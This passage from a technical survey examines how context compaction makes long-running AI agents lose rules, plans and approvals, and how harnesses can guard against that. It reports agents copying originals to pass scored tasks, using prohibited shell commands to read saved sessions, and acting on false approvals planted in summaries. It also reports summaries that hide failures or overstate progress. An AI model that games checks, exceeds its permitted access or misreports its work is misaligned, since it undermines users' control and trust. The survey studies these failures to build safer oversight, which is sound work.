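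The harness must also find the rules. Wang and colleagues tested this step by having a small model read every user message and copy any constraint to a separate list, which the harness added to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. In two-choice questions about what to do next, models picked the option that followed the constraint 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% of the time without it. This method reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a project file.

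### What happens to the task

Losing a rule may not stop an agent from finishing its task, so other researchers have measured task completion. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: web searches for hard-to-find facts, software repairs and office tasks.

The researchers interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and had one of twelve models shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from there with the original task instruction and the shortened history. It could take no more actions than the successful run had needed to finish.

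On average, agents completed 56.7% of these tasks. Summaries by Claude Opus 5 led to the best result, 68.5%, and those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to the worst, 46.0%. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the cap on actions, since even an agent with its full history might sometimes need a few more steps than it took in one successful run.

The effect of compaction depended on the kind of task and how far the agent had got.

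| Point of compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, with the changed files but no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A search agent's findings exist only in its context, so compaction can lose more of them as the search goes on. A coding agent's progress is partly in the files it has changed, which compaction doesn't touch. Early in a coding task, agents did about as well with no history as with a summary. Later, the summary helped, probably because it recorded things the files don't show, such as which fixes the agent had already rejected.

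Woolford and Suzuki describe a related experiment in which Sun and colleagues had agents continue a repair from the same files, with either the full history or only a summary. The summaries could keep the name of the right file and the relevant code but lose the progress needed to finish the repair.

Chen and colleagues also found that, in failed runs, agents were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work they had already done when a summary had left out something critical. Of the agents that stopped early with a wrong result, 57% had a summary that presented an open guess as settled, compared with 46% of those that ran out of actions. These are correlations, but the second pattern is more worrying for self-reports, because an agent that takes a guess as settled has no reason to report a problem, while one that keeps repeating itself may notice that it is making no progress.

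A harness could avoid some of this damage by postponing compactions that are likely to do harm, if these could be predicted. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) tested this by replaying sessions several times from the points where compaction occurred. The signals available at those points barely separated harmful compactions from harmless ones. The study used one agent model and a very small window of 4,096 tokens, so prediction might work better with other signals or larger systems.

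### Benchmarks on which compaction does little harm

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents cope well with compaction. It tested agents on long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper's methods in code or rebuilding a program from its behaviour, while varying how early the harness compacted the context.

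Lowering the compaction threshold from 380,000 tokens to 160,000 made almost no difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The OpenAI models' contexts averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lower threshold and at most two at the higher one. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-reproduction tasks, however, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could read did not improve any model's performance.

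Methods that discarded more could lower scores substantially, but not for every model. When the harness removed old reasoning before summarising, GPT-5.4's score on the same tasks fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's did not fall. Summaries written by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same effect on GPT-5.4 and again made little difference to Opus.

The study used only three papers and two programs, with two runs of each task in each configuration, so it could have missed a moderate loss. It also mostly compared many compactions with few, rather than with none.

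Differences between the tests may explain why these results don't match the heavy losses in *CompAct-Bench*. Salle and colleagues' agents had hours to work and could reread their own files, while Chen and colleagues' agents had no spare actions. If compaction mainly makes an agent repeat work, a generous limit lets it succeed more slowly instead of failing. Salle and colleagues also fixed the goals at the start, and no user added instructions later.

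### How a passed task can hide a lost rule

The same study shows that summaries can lose rules while the score stays steady. The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet or submit something derived from the original. The prompt for the summaries explicitly called for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary omitted about one of these rules, the tenth about two and the thirtieth nearly all three.

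| Model | Rules missing from a typical summary, out of three |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |

Yet GPT-5.3-Codex's scores on these tasks hardly changed with the compaction threshold. The score comes from running the finished program and comparing its behaviour with the original's. A copy of the original would pass, so the score does not measure whether the agent still knew the rules.

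In the runs where agents cheated, they had started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context, so it isn't clear that the missing rules caused the cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating could even have caused the omissions, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

Real sessions show the same uneven loss. The researchers examined 44 coding sessions between people and agents and found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge. Summaries lost 6.2% of statements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can tell from the finished code what the user wanted built, but the code usually contains no trace of an instruction like "don't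 touch the payment module".

The 81% kept in the real sessions is far higher than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but the sessions, models and mixture of instructions all differed. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions described features, which summaries usually keep. In both studies, instructions about how to work were among the most likely to disappear.

### What each check can miss

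Since an agent can lose a rule without breaking it, and break a rule it still has, no single test covers everything.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent about an earlier fact | Whether it can produce that fact | Facts nobody asks about, and whether the agent would use the fact without a reminder |
| Look for the rule in the summary | Loss of the rule, even if it has done no harm yet | Whether the agent will obey the rule |
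| Offer the agent a chance to break the rule | Violations, whatever the agent says about them | Lost rules that the agent happens not to break |
| Score the finished task | Losses that spoil the result | Broken rules that don't affect the result, and time spent redoing work |

Recall questions, including Factory's, also hint to the agent that there was something to remember. Woolford and Suzuki argue that such questions can't detect most of the problems users complain about, such as an agent that still has a plan but no longer treats it as settled.

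All four checks also require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Chen's program could recognise an email to an outside address because Chen had written the rule. In ordinary use, the instruction that matters may be a remark in the middle of a long conversation, and a check can protect it only if the harness has identified it as a rule.

### Testing whether a system knows what it lost

None of these checks measures self-knowledge directly. A system that loses half its history but can identify which half is missing could look it up, while one that loses less without detecting the loss may act on false assumptions about what happened. *What to Keep, What to Forget* proposes three tests that go beyond the usual scores, under the name COMPACT-Bench. The proposal is unrelated to the similarly named benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

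The test of *loss attribution* compares what a compaction method predicts it has kept with what the agent can later recall. The comparison has to be made fact by fact, because the totals can match even when the prediction is wrong about particular facts. Suppose a session contains twelve facts, the method predicts that eight will survive, and the agent later recalls eight. If only five facts are in both groups, the prediction is a poor guide to what the agent needs to look up.

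The timing of the prediction matters too. A summariser still has access to the whole history and can, in principle, list what it is leaving out. The agent lacks this advantage once the history is gone. A fair test would need to mix facts that were really lost with invented ones, so that the agent couldn't score well by always reporting a loss.

The test of *reversibility* measures whether the system can recover something the method dropped when a later question calls for it. The survey includes a small experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model read a long document containing twelve facts. When each summary overwrote the model's working memory, the model recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts at the end. When the system kept the full text and retrieved the relevant part for each question, recall stayed near 95%. But the system did every lookup for the model, whereas the coding agents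 in Pi had to decide for themselves to search and seldom searched for earlier decisions.

The third test measures whether a system's confidence is *calibrated* after compaction. In a calibrated system, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A calibrated agent could decline to answer, or search the full history, when its confidence was low. The survey's two experiments measured only recall, so they didn't test calibration or loss attribution.

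Calibration alone would also be too easy to achieve. An agent that remembers half the facts and gives every answer with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The test would also have to measure whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

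## How should long-running agents be built if their self-reports cannot be relied on?

An agent that can't report what it has lost can still work dependably if its harness stores the important facts and checks them before anything irreversible happens. The developer has to decide what to tell the agent after compaction, what to keep outside its context, what to check before it continues, and when to involve a person. Experiments support some of these choices, but much of the other published advice comes from companies describing what worked for them, without showing how much each measure contributed.

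### What to tell the agent

A compaction notice costs very little, but developers disagree about what it should contain.

| Harness | How the notice describes the older text | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | A summary has replaced it | No instruction |
| Claude Code | The newest messages are unchanged, but the summary predates them and may be out of date | Carry on as if there had been no break, and read the full transcript if necessary |
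| Hermes | The summary is background, and its questions already have answers | Respond only to the newest user message |
| transparent-compact-pi | Tool outputs and reasoning are missing, and what remains are earlier claims | Check the project's files and search the history |

Hermes's wording is meant to stop an agent from answering an old request twice. But most compactions in everyday coding happen while the agent is still working, so a request in the summary may be unfinished. An agent that treats every earlier request as finished could skip it.

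*Four-Layer Compression* (claude-code-inspect.pages.dev) reproduces an earlier Claude Code notice that sometimes ended with an instruction to continue "without asking the user any further questions". This suits an agent working overnight with nobody to answer, but it is risky if the agent was waiting for approval when compaction happened.

The case for having an agent continue without mentioning the summary is mainly practical. barazany.dev's *Claude Code's Compaction Engine* describes a design in which an agent that was already working alone is told not to recap or acknowledge the summary. A recap uses tokens and may have no reader. A strong warning can also stall the work. In Kwon's tests, agents told not to trust their memory referred every request to a person.

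Newer models may also need less guidance if they can judge how far to trust a summary. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. This shows that instructions can stop being useful, but it does not test whether models still need compaction notices.

It makes sense to tell an agent what was removed, because otherwise it has little reason to look for it. In the Pi experiment, agents used the recovery tool in 26 of 35 runs with full guidance and in 16 of 35 without it. Woolford and Suzuki say the guidance told agents what kind of gap they had, not what to ask. The guidance's effect on whether agents kept their plan remains uncertain.

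The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. An agent can carry on without a recap and still treat the summary's claims as unconfirmed. The phrase "as if the break never happened" becomes misleading when the agent applies it to its evidence. Before the break, the agent had the test output in its context, and afterwards it may have only a sentence about the tests. A notice could combine both aims:

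> A summary has replaced messages 1 to 212. It leaves out tool results and reasoning, and its statements are claims made earlier in the conversation. One action is unconfirmed, the database backup requested at 14:02 (job 4172). The history tool can search the full record, including past decisions. Continue the task without a recap.

This would add fewer than about 100 tokens. Nobody has tested this wording, but each part responds to a problem that researchers have observed.

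The harness should fill in the factual parts of the notice from its own records, because a summariser can be wrong about what it kept. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes a pilot in which a summary stated that ten facts had been maintained but contained none of them. According to Gormes' *Context Compression and Caching*, a copy of Hermes's documentation, Hermes drops the middle of the conversation without summarising it if it is too long for the summarising model. Hermes logs a warning, but the agent is not told, and a notice that always announces a summary would be false in that case.

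### What to keep outside the context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends testing a summary prompt on complex sessions, first making sure it captures everything relevant and then cutting what is superfluous. This is sensible, but the guide also warns that a detail may turn out to matter only later. Some information therefore needs to be stored where the summariser can't remove it.

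**Standing rules.** Constraint pinning has good experimental support, and the harness can pin a rule such as "Never deploy on Fridays" with a short file. In Claude Code, a rule that must persist belongs in the project's main CLAUDE.md file, according to Anthropic's documentation. Rules in subfolders or tied to particular file paths load when the agent works on a matching file, and compaction then summarises them along with everything else.

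Saha tested the same principle by having Claude Haiku 4.5 audit 64 source files in one session, while the harness compacted the context whenever it reached about 100,000 tokens. At the start, the model read ten invented facts, such as a code for a build freeze, from a file that was then deleted. In one run the facts were only in the conversation, while in the other the harness also stored them separately and put them back into the context after every compaction.

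| | Facts only in the conversation | Facts stored by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Compactions | 108 | 138 |
| Summaries containing all ten facts | 2 | 53 |
| Summaries containing none | 106 | 85 |
| Compactions after which the agent had all ten | 2 | 138 |

The last 72 summaries in the second run contained none of the facts, even though the harness kept giving them to the summariser. This didn't affect the agent, which received the facts again each time. Each delivery took about 240 tokens, for a total of about 34,000 over the run.

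Both agents listed all ten facts in their reports, so the final scores alone would not have shown the difference between them. The agent without a store had found the facts by searching the harness's saved session files, using shell commands that its instructions prohibited. The experiment had only one run per condition, and Saha built both the store and the test, so the results show that automatic delivery works but not how much it helps in ordinary use.

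**Task state.** The store in that experiment didn't include the plan for the audit. The agent lost track of the plan, skipped two of the sixteen phases and later wrote about "Phase 52: Files 203–206", which did not exist. The summaries carried the invented plan forward. With a file listing the finished and unfinished steps, the agent could have checked that plan.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a progress file that a new session reads alongside the project's Git history (its saved record of changes). AI Engineer (2026) describes a companion file that lists each feature and whether it passes its tests. This advice comes from developers' practice. If the agent can mark its own work as passed, the companion file stores another self-report, so it is safer for the harness to set that mark from the test result.

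**Decisions with their reasons.** A conclusion alone may not survive the next doubt. Woolford and Suzuki recommend keeping a decision together with the doubt it resolved, or at least recording that the agent settled the question and where to find the explanation. In their case, a useful entry would have been:

> The plan is to replace the copy function from an extension. It was unclear whether extensions could reach it, but they can, because Pi gives them the live screen object. The replacement has not been built yet.

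This entry would have addressed the objection that led most agents to drop the plan. The agent has to write the entry in visible text when it makes the decision, because many providers hide the model's reasoning and Claude Code doesn't keep it in readable form. This adds a sentence or two for each important decision. The recommendation fits their results, but they didn't test a decision log.

An agent may not write such notes by itself. In five of Saha's coding runs with an empty memory store, agents wrote at most one note per run despite having the tools and instructions for using them. When compaction is near, Inspect reminds any agent with a memory tool to save decisions, discoveries, file paths and next steps. The reminder is on by default for most compaction methods, but off when a developer directly selects the provider's own compaction. Inspect gives no figures on how well the reminder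 works.

After compaction, Inspect clears the saved content from the message history because it is now in a file. If the agent wrote "backup complete" too early, that claim could remain in the file after the evidence against it has gone from the context. Notes therefore need a source and a time, and a confirmed result should link to the tool output that confirmed it.

Keeping the full transcript is a good default, since a harness can't recover what it has deleted. In Inspect, compaction changes only what the model receives, and the agent's stored history keeps every message. But the transcript may contain passwords or private data, so access needs limits. One of Saha's agents searched outside its project for a task specification that had never existed, and read the memory system's design document on the developer's disk.

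The harness should keep the summaries too, in a form people can read. According to Chu, OpenAI examined summaries written during the training of two models and flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's for instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. Developers can search plain-text summaries like Pi's for such instructions. They can't search OpenAI's encrypted item, so those who use it need a separate record of rules, approvals and unfinished actions.

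### Making recovery tools useful

A recovery tool can be as simple as the location of the transcript, which Claude Code includes in its notice. The agent then searches the file with its ordinary tools. This takes little work to build, but the agent has to guess which words to search for, and long results use up the space that compaction freed.

The pi-vcc tool adds commands for searching, listing and expanding old entries. In transparent-compact-pi, a second agent does the searching, which takes another model call, and that agent can make mistakes. In the Pi experiment, runs that used the pi-vcc tool made about 3.8 calls each, compared with 1.4 for runs that used the transparent-compact-pi tool. These figures don't include the second agent's own work, so they don't show which tool used less compute overall.

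Runs in which agents looked something up were more often successful.

| Method | Kept the plan after using the tool | Kept the plan without using it |
|---|---|---|
| transparent-compact-pi | 20 of 26 (77%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| pi-vcc | 11 of 25 (44%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

Agents that were already more careful may have used the tool more, so this doesn't show that the lookups caused the success.

Agents often ignore these tools because nothing in the context points to what they could find. In one of Saha's coding runs, the agent had instructions for searching a store that held four relevant notes, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. In two other runs, the harness provided a short list of the notes at the start, and both agents began using the memory tools within seconds. The notes recorded an earlier session, so the agent without the list had no sign that anything was missing. The agents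 in Pi had just lost part of their own session and used recovery tools much more often.

A harness could avoid this problem by making the first lookup itself. After each compaction, it could search the record for the latest decision about the current task and add it, with its source, to the new context. This looks promising because, in the Pi results, five of the six agents that recovered their plan adopted it at once. But the search can also return a decision that the user has since changed, so it should return any later corrections too.

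### What to check after compaction

An agent is poorly placed to choose all its own checks, because it will test what seems doubtful, and after compaction a false claim may look settled. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, gives an example from Google's tests with Pokémon. Gemini 2.5 Pro came to believe that it had to bring a guard some tea, which is true only in a later version of the game, and it spent many hours looking for the tea without ever questioning that belief.

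The harness should run checks that have a definite answer, while the agent can handle those that depend on what the task means.

| What to check | Harness | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Compare them with the last recorded versions and report changes | Reread those that affect the next step |
| Test results | Confirm that the code hasn't changed since the recorded run, or run the tests again | Work out what a failure means |
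| Approvals | Look up who approved which action, and whether the approval still stands | Request a missing approval |
| Half-finished actions | Ask the service concerned for their current status | Find work that is safe in the meantime |
| Tools | Confirm that the recovery and approval tools are still available | Use them when needed |

This division rests on engineering judgement, although experiments support parts of it.

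Anthropic says that Claude Code rereads up to five files that the agent has used, starting with the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its location. The agent therefore has the current text of some files instead of a summary's description of them. In the main Pi experiment, 48 of the 49 agents that kept their plan had reread the file containing the copy function, but so had many that dropped their plan. Rereading was therefore close to necessary for keeping the plan in that experiment, but the agent also had to interpret the code correctly.

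A harness should record the exact version of the code that each test result covers, because "all tests pass" may have been true only before the last edit. Running every test after each compaction could take hours, so the harness can first compare the files and repeat the tests only if something has changed or the next step is hard to undo. Anthropic's three-agent harness for building applications has a separate evaluator. Since model judges tend to accept confident reports, such an evaluator should run the software itself instead of grading another agent's account of it.

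Adding a correct record of approvals next to a false summary isn't enough to stop an agent from taking forbidden actions. When Chu planted false approvals in summaries, the next agent took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Appending the true permissions reduced this only to 42, while replacing the false sentence with neutral filler reduced it to one. In practice, a harness may be unable to identify which sentence to remove, but it can block the action unless its own approval record allows it, whatever the summary contains.

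The harness also has to check which tools the agent still has after compaction, because some can be lost. OpenAI's encrypted compaction item preserves tools that the developer added partway through the conversation if compaction runs automatically, but not if the developer triggers it explicitly. In either case, the developer has to resupply any tools defined only for a single request. Otherwise, an agent might have an instruction to request approval but no tool for doing so.

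Half-finished actions need the most care, since repeating them can be as harmful as skipping them. The harness can record each action before starting it, with an identifier and a status such as "requested", "confirmed" or "failed". Actions with no recorded result are then easy to identify after compaction. Anthropic's developer guide to context tools recommends clearing "re-fetchable" tool results. The reply to a payment or backup request may not be possible to fetch again, so the harness should keep it until it has confirmed the outcome.

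### When to involve a person and what users should be told

Asking a person after every compaction would be impractical, because some sessions are compacted dozens of times. The harness should pause for human input when the next action is hard to undo and it can't verify that the conditions for that action are met, when two records conflict, or when an approval is missing. Woolford and Suzuki found reports from users whose agents, after a compaction, had acted on plans still awaiting approval. An approval request should therefore stay open in the harness until a person answers it.

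In routine cases, a visible marker in the conversation is enough if it shows which messages the summary replaced and lets the user read and correct the summary. Users of a chat app particularly need this because they can often still scroll through the whole conversation. limitededitionjonathan's *Ultimate Guide* explains to Claude users that compaction affects the working context the model uses for its replies. A user can therefore refer to a message that is still on the screen but no longer in the model's context.

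A short notice to the user might read:

> The assistant is now working from a summary of messages before 15:10. It may not have the exact wording of earlier instructions. You can view or correct the summary.

In EshAlora's thriller, such a notice could have prompted the user to restore the missing events before the model guessed at them. It wouldn't help users who don't remember what they said, and people may ignore a notice they see often. The harness should therefore show a stronger alert only when it has found an actual problem.

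Users can also intervene before compaction. Anthropic lets Claude Code users choose what a summary should focus on, summarise only part of a conversation, or see what is taking up the context. These controls help when the user knows what will matter later. They can't replace automatic storage of rules and approvals, because the user may be away when the context fills.

### An unconfirmed backup

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Back up the customer database. Once you've confirmed the backup, run the migration." A migration changes the structure of a database, and a mistake in one can destroy data. At 14:02 the agent requests the backup, and the backup service replies that it has accepted job 4172. While the job runs, the agent reads a long description of the database, and at 14:06 the harness compacts the context.

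The summary contains the line, "Customer database backed up. Next step: run the migration." The summariser has recorded an accepted backup request as a finished backup. An agent that relies on this might write, "I've backed up the database and will now start the migration." If the backup failed, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone needs to restore the data.

The harness's own record of the backup job shows a request but no confirmation. After compaction, the harness adds this information to the notice and blocks commands that would change the live database. The agent can then accurately write, "I have a record of requesting a backup at 14:02, but no confirmation that it finished. I'll prepare the migration while the harness checks job 4172."

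The harness asks the backup service about that job, and the answer determines what the agent may do.

| Status of job 4172 | What the agent may do | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Prepare the migration and test it on a copy | The live migration and a second backup |
| Failed | Request a new backup under the user's original instruction | The live migration |
| Finished | Continue preparing while the harness checks the backup | The live migration until the checks pass |
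| Unknown | Work that changes nothing, and a report to the user | The live migration and a second backup |

A job with an unknown status may not have failed. The service may have started it and lost only the reply, and a second request could slow the database or overwrite an older backup. If the harness can't determine the job's status, the user should get a specific question: "The backup service accepted job 4172 at 14:02 but now has no record of it. The migration is on hold. Should I start a new backup?"

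When the service reports that the job has finished, the harness still has to check that the backup is complete and comes from the right database. The strongest check is to restore the backup to a separate test database, which takes time and storage but is worthwhile for important data. The harness also checks the live database's current version, in case the agent or someone else has already started the migration.

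If these checks pass, the agent can run the migration without asking again, because the user approved it on condition that the agent confirmed the backup. The harness should prompt the user for a new decision if they have withdrawn the approval, or if so much data has changed since 14:02 that the backup no longer gives the protection they wanted.

The harness might have avoided the problem by compacting before the agent requested the backup or, if the context had enough room, after the backup was confirmed. Earendil says that Pi normally checks whether to compact at the end of a turn, but may have to compact partway through if the context overflows. A backup can also continue after the turn ends. Better timing would make this problem rarer, but the harness would still need to block the migration until it had confirmed the backup.
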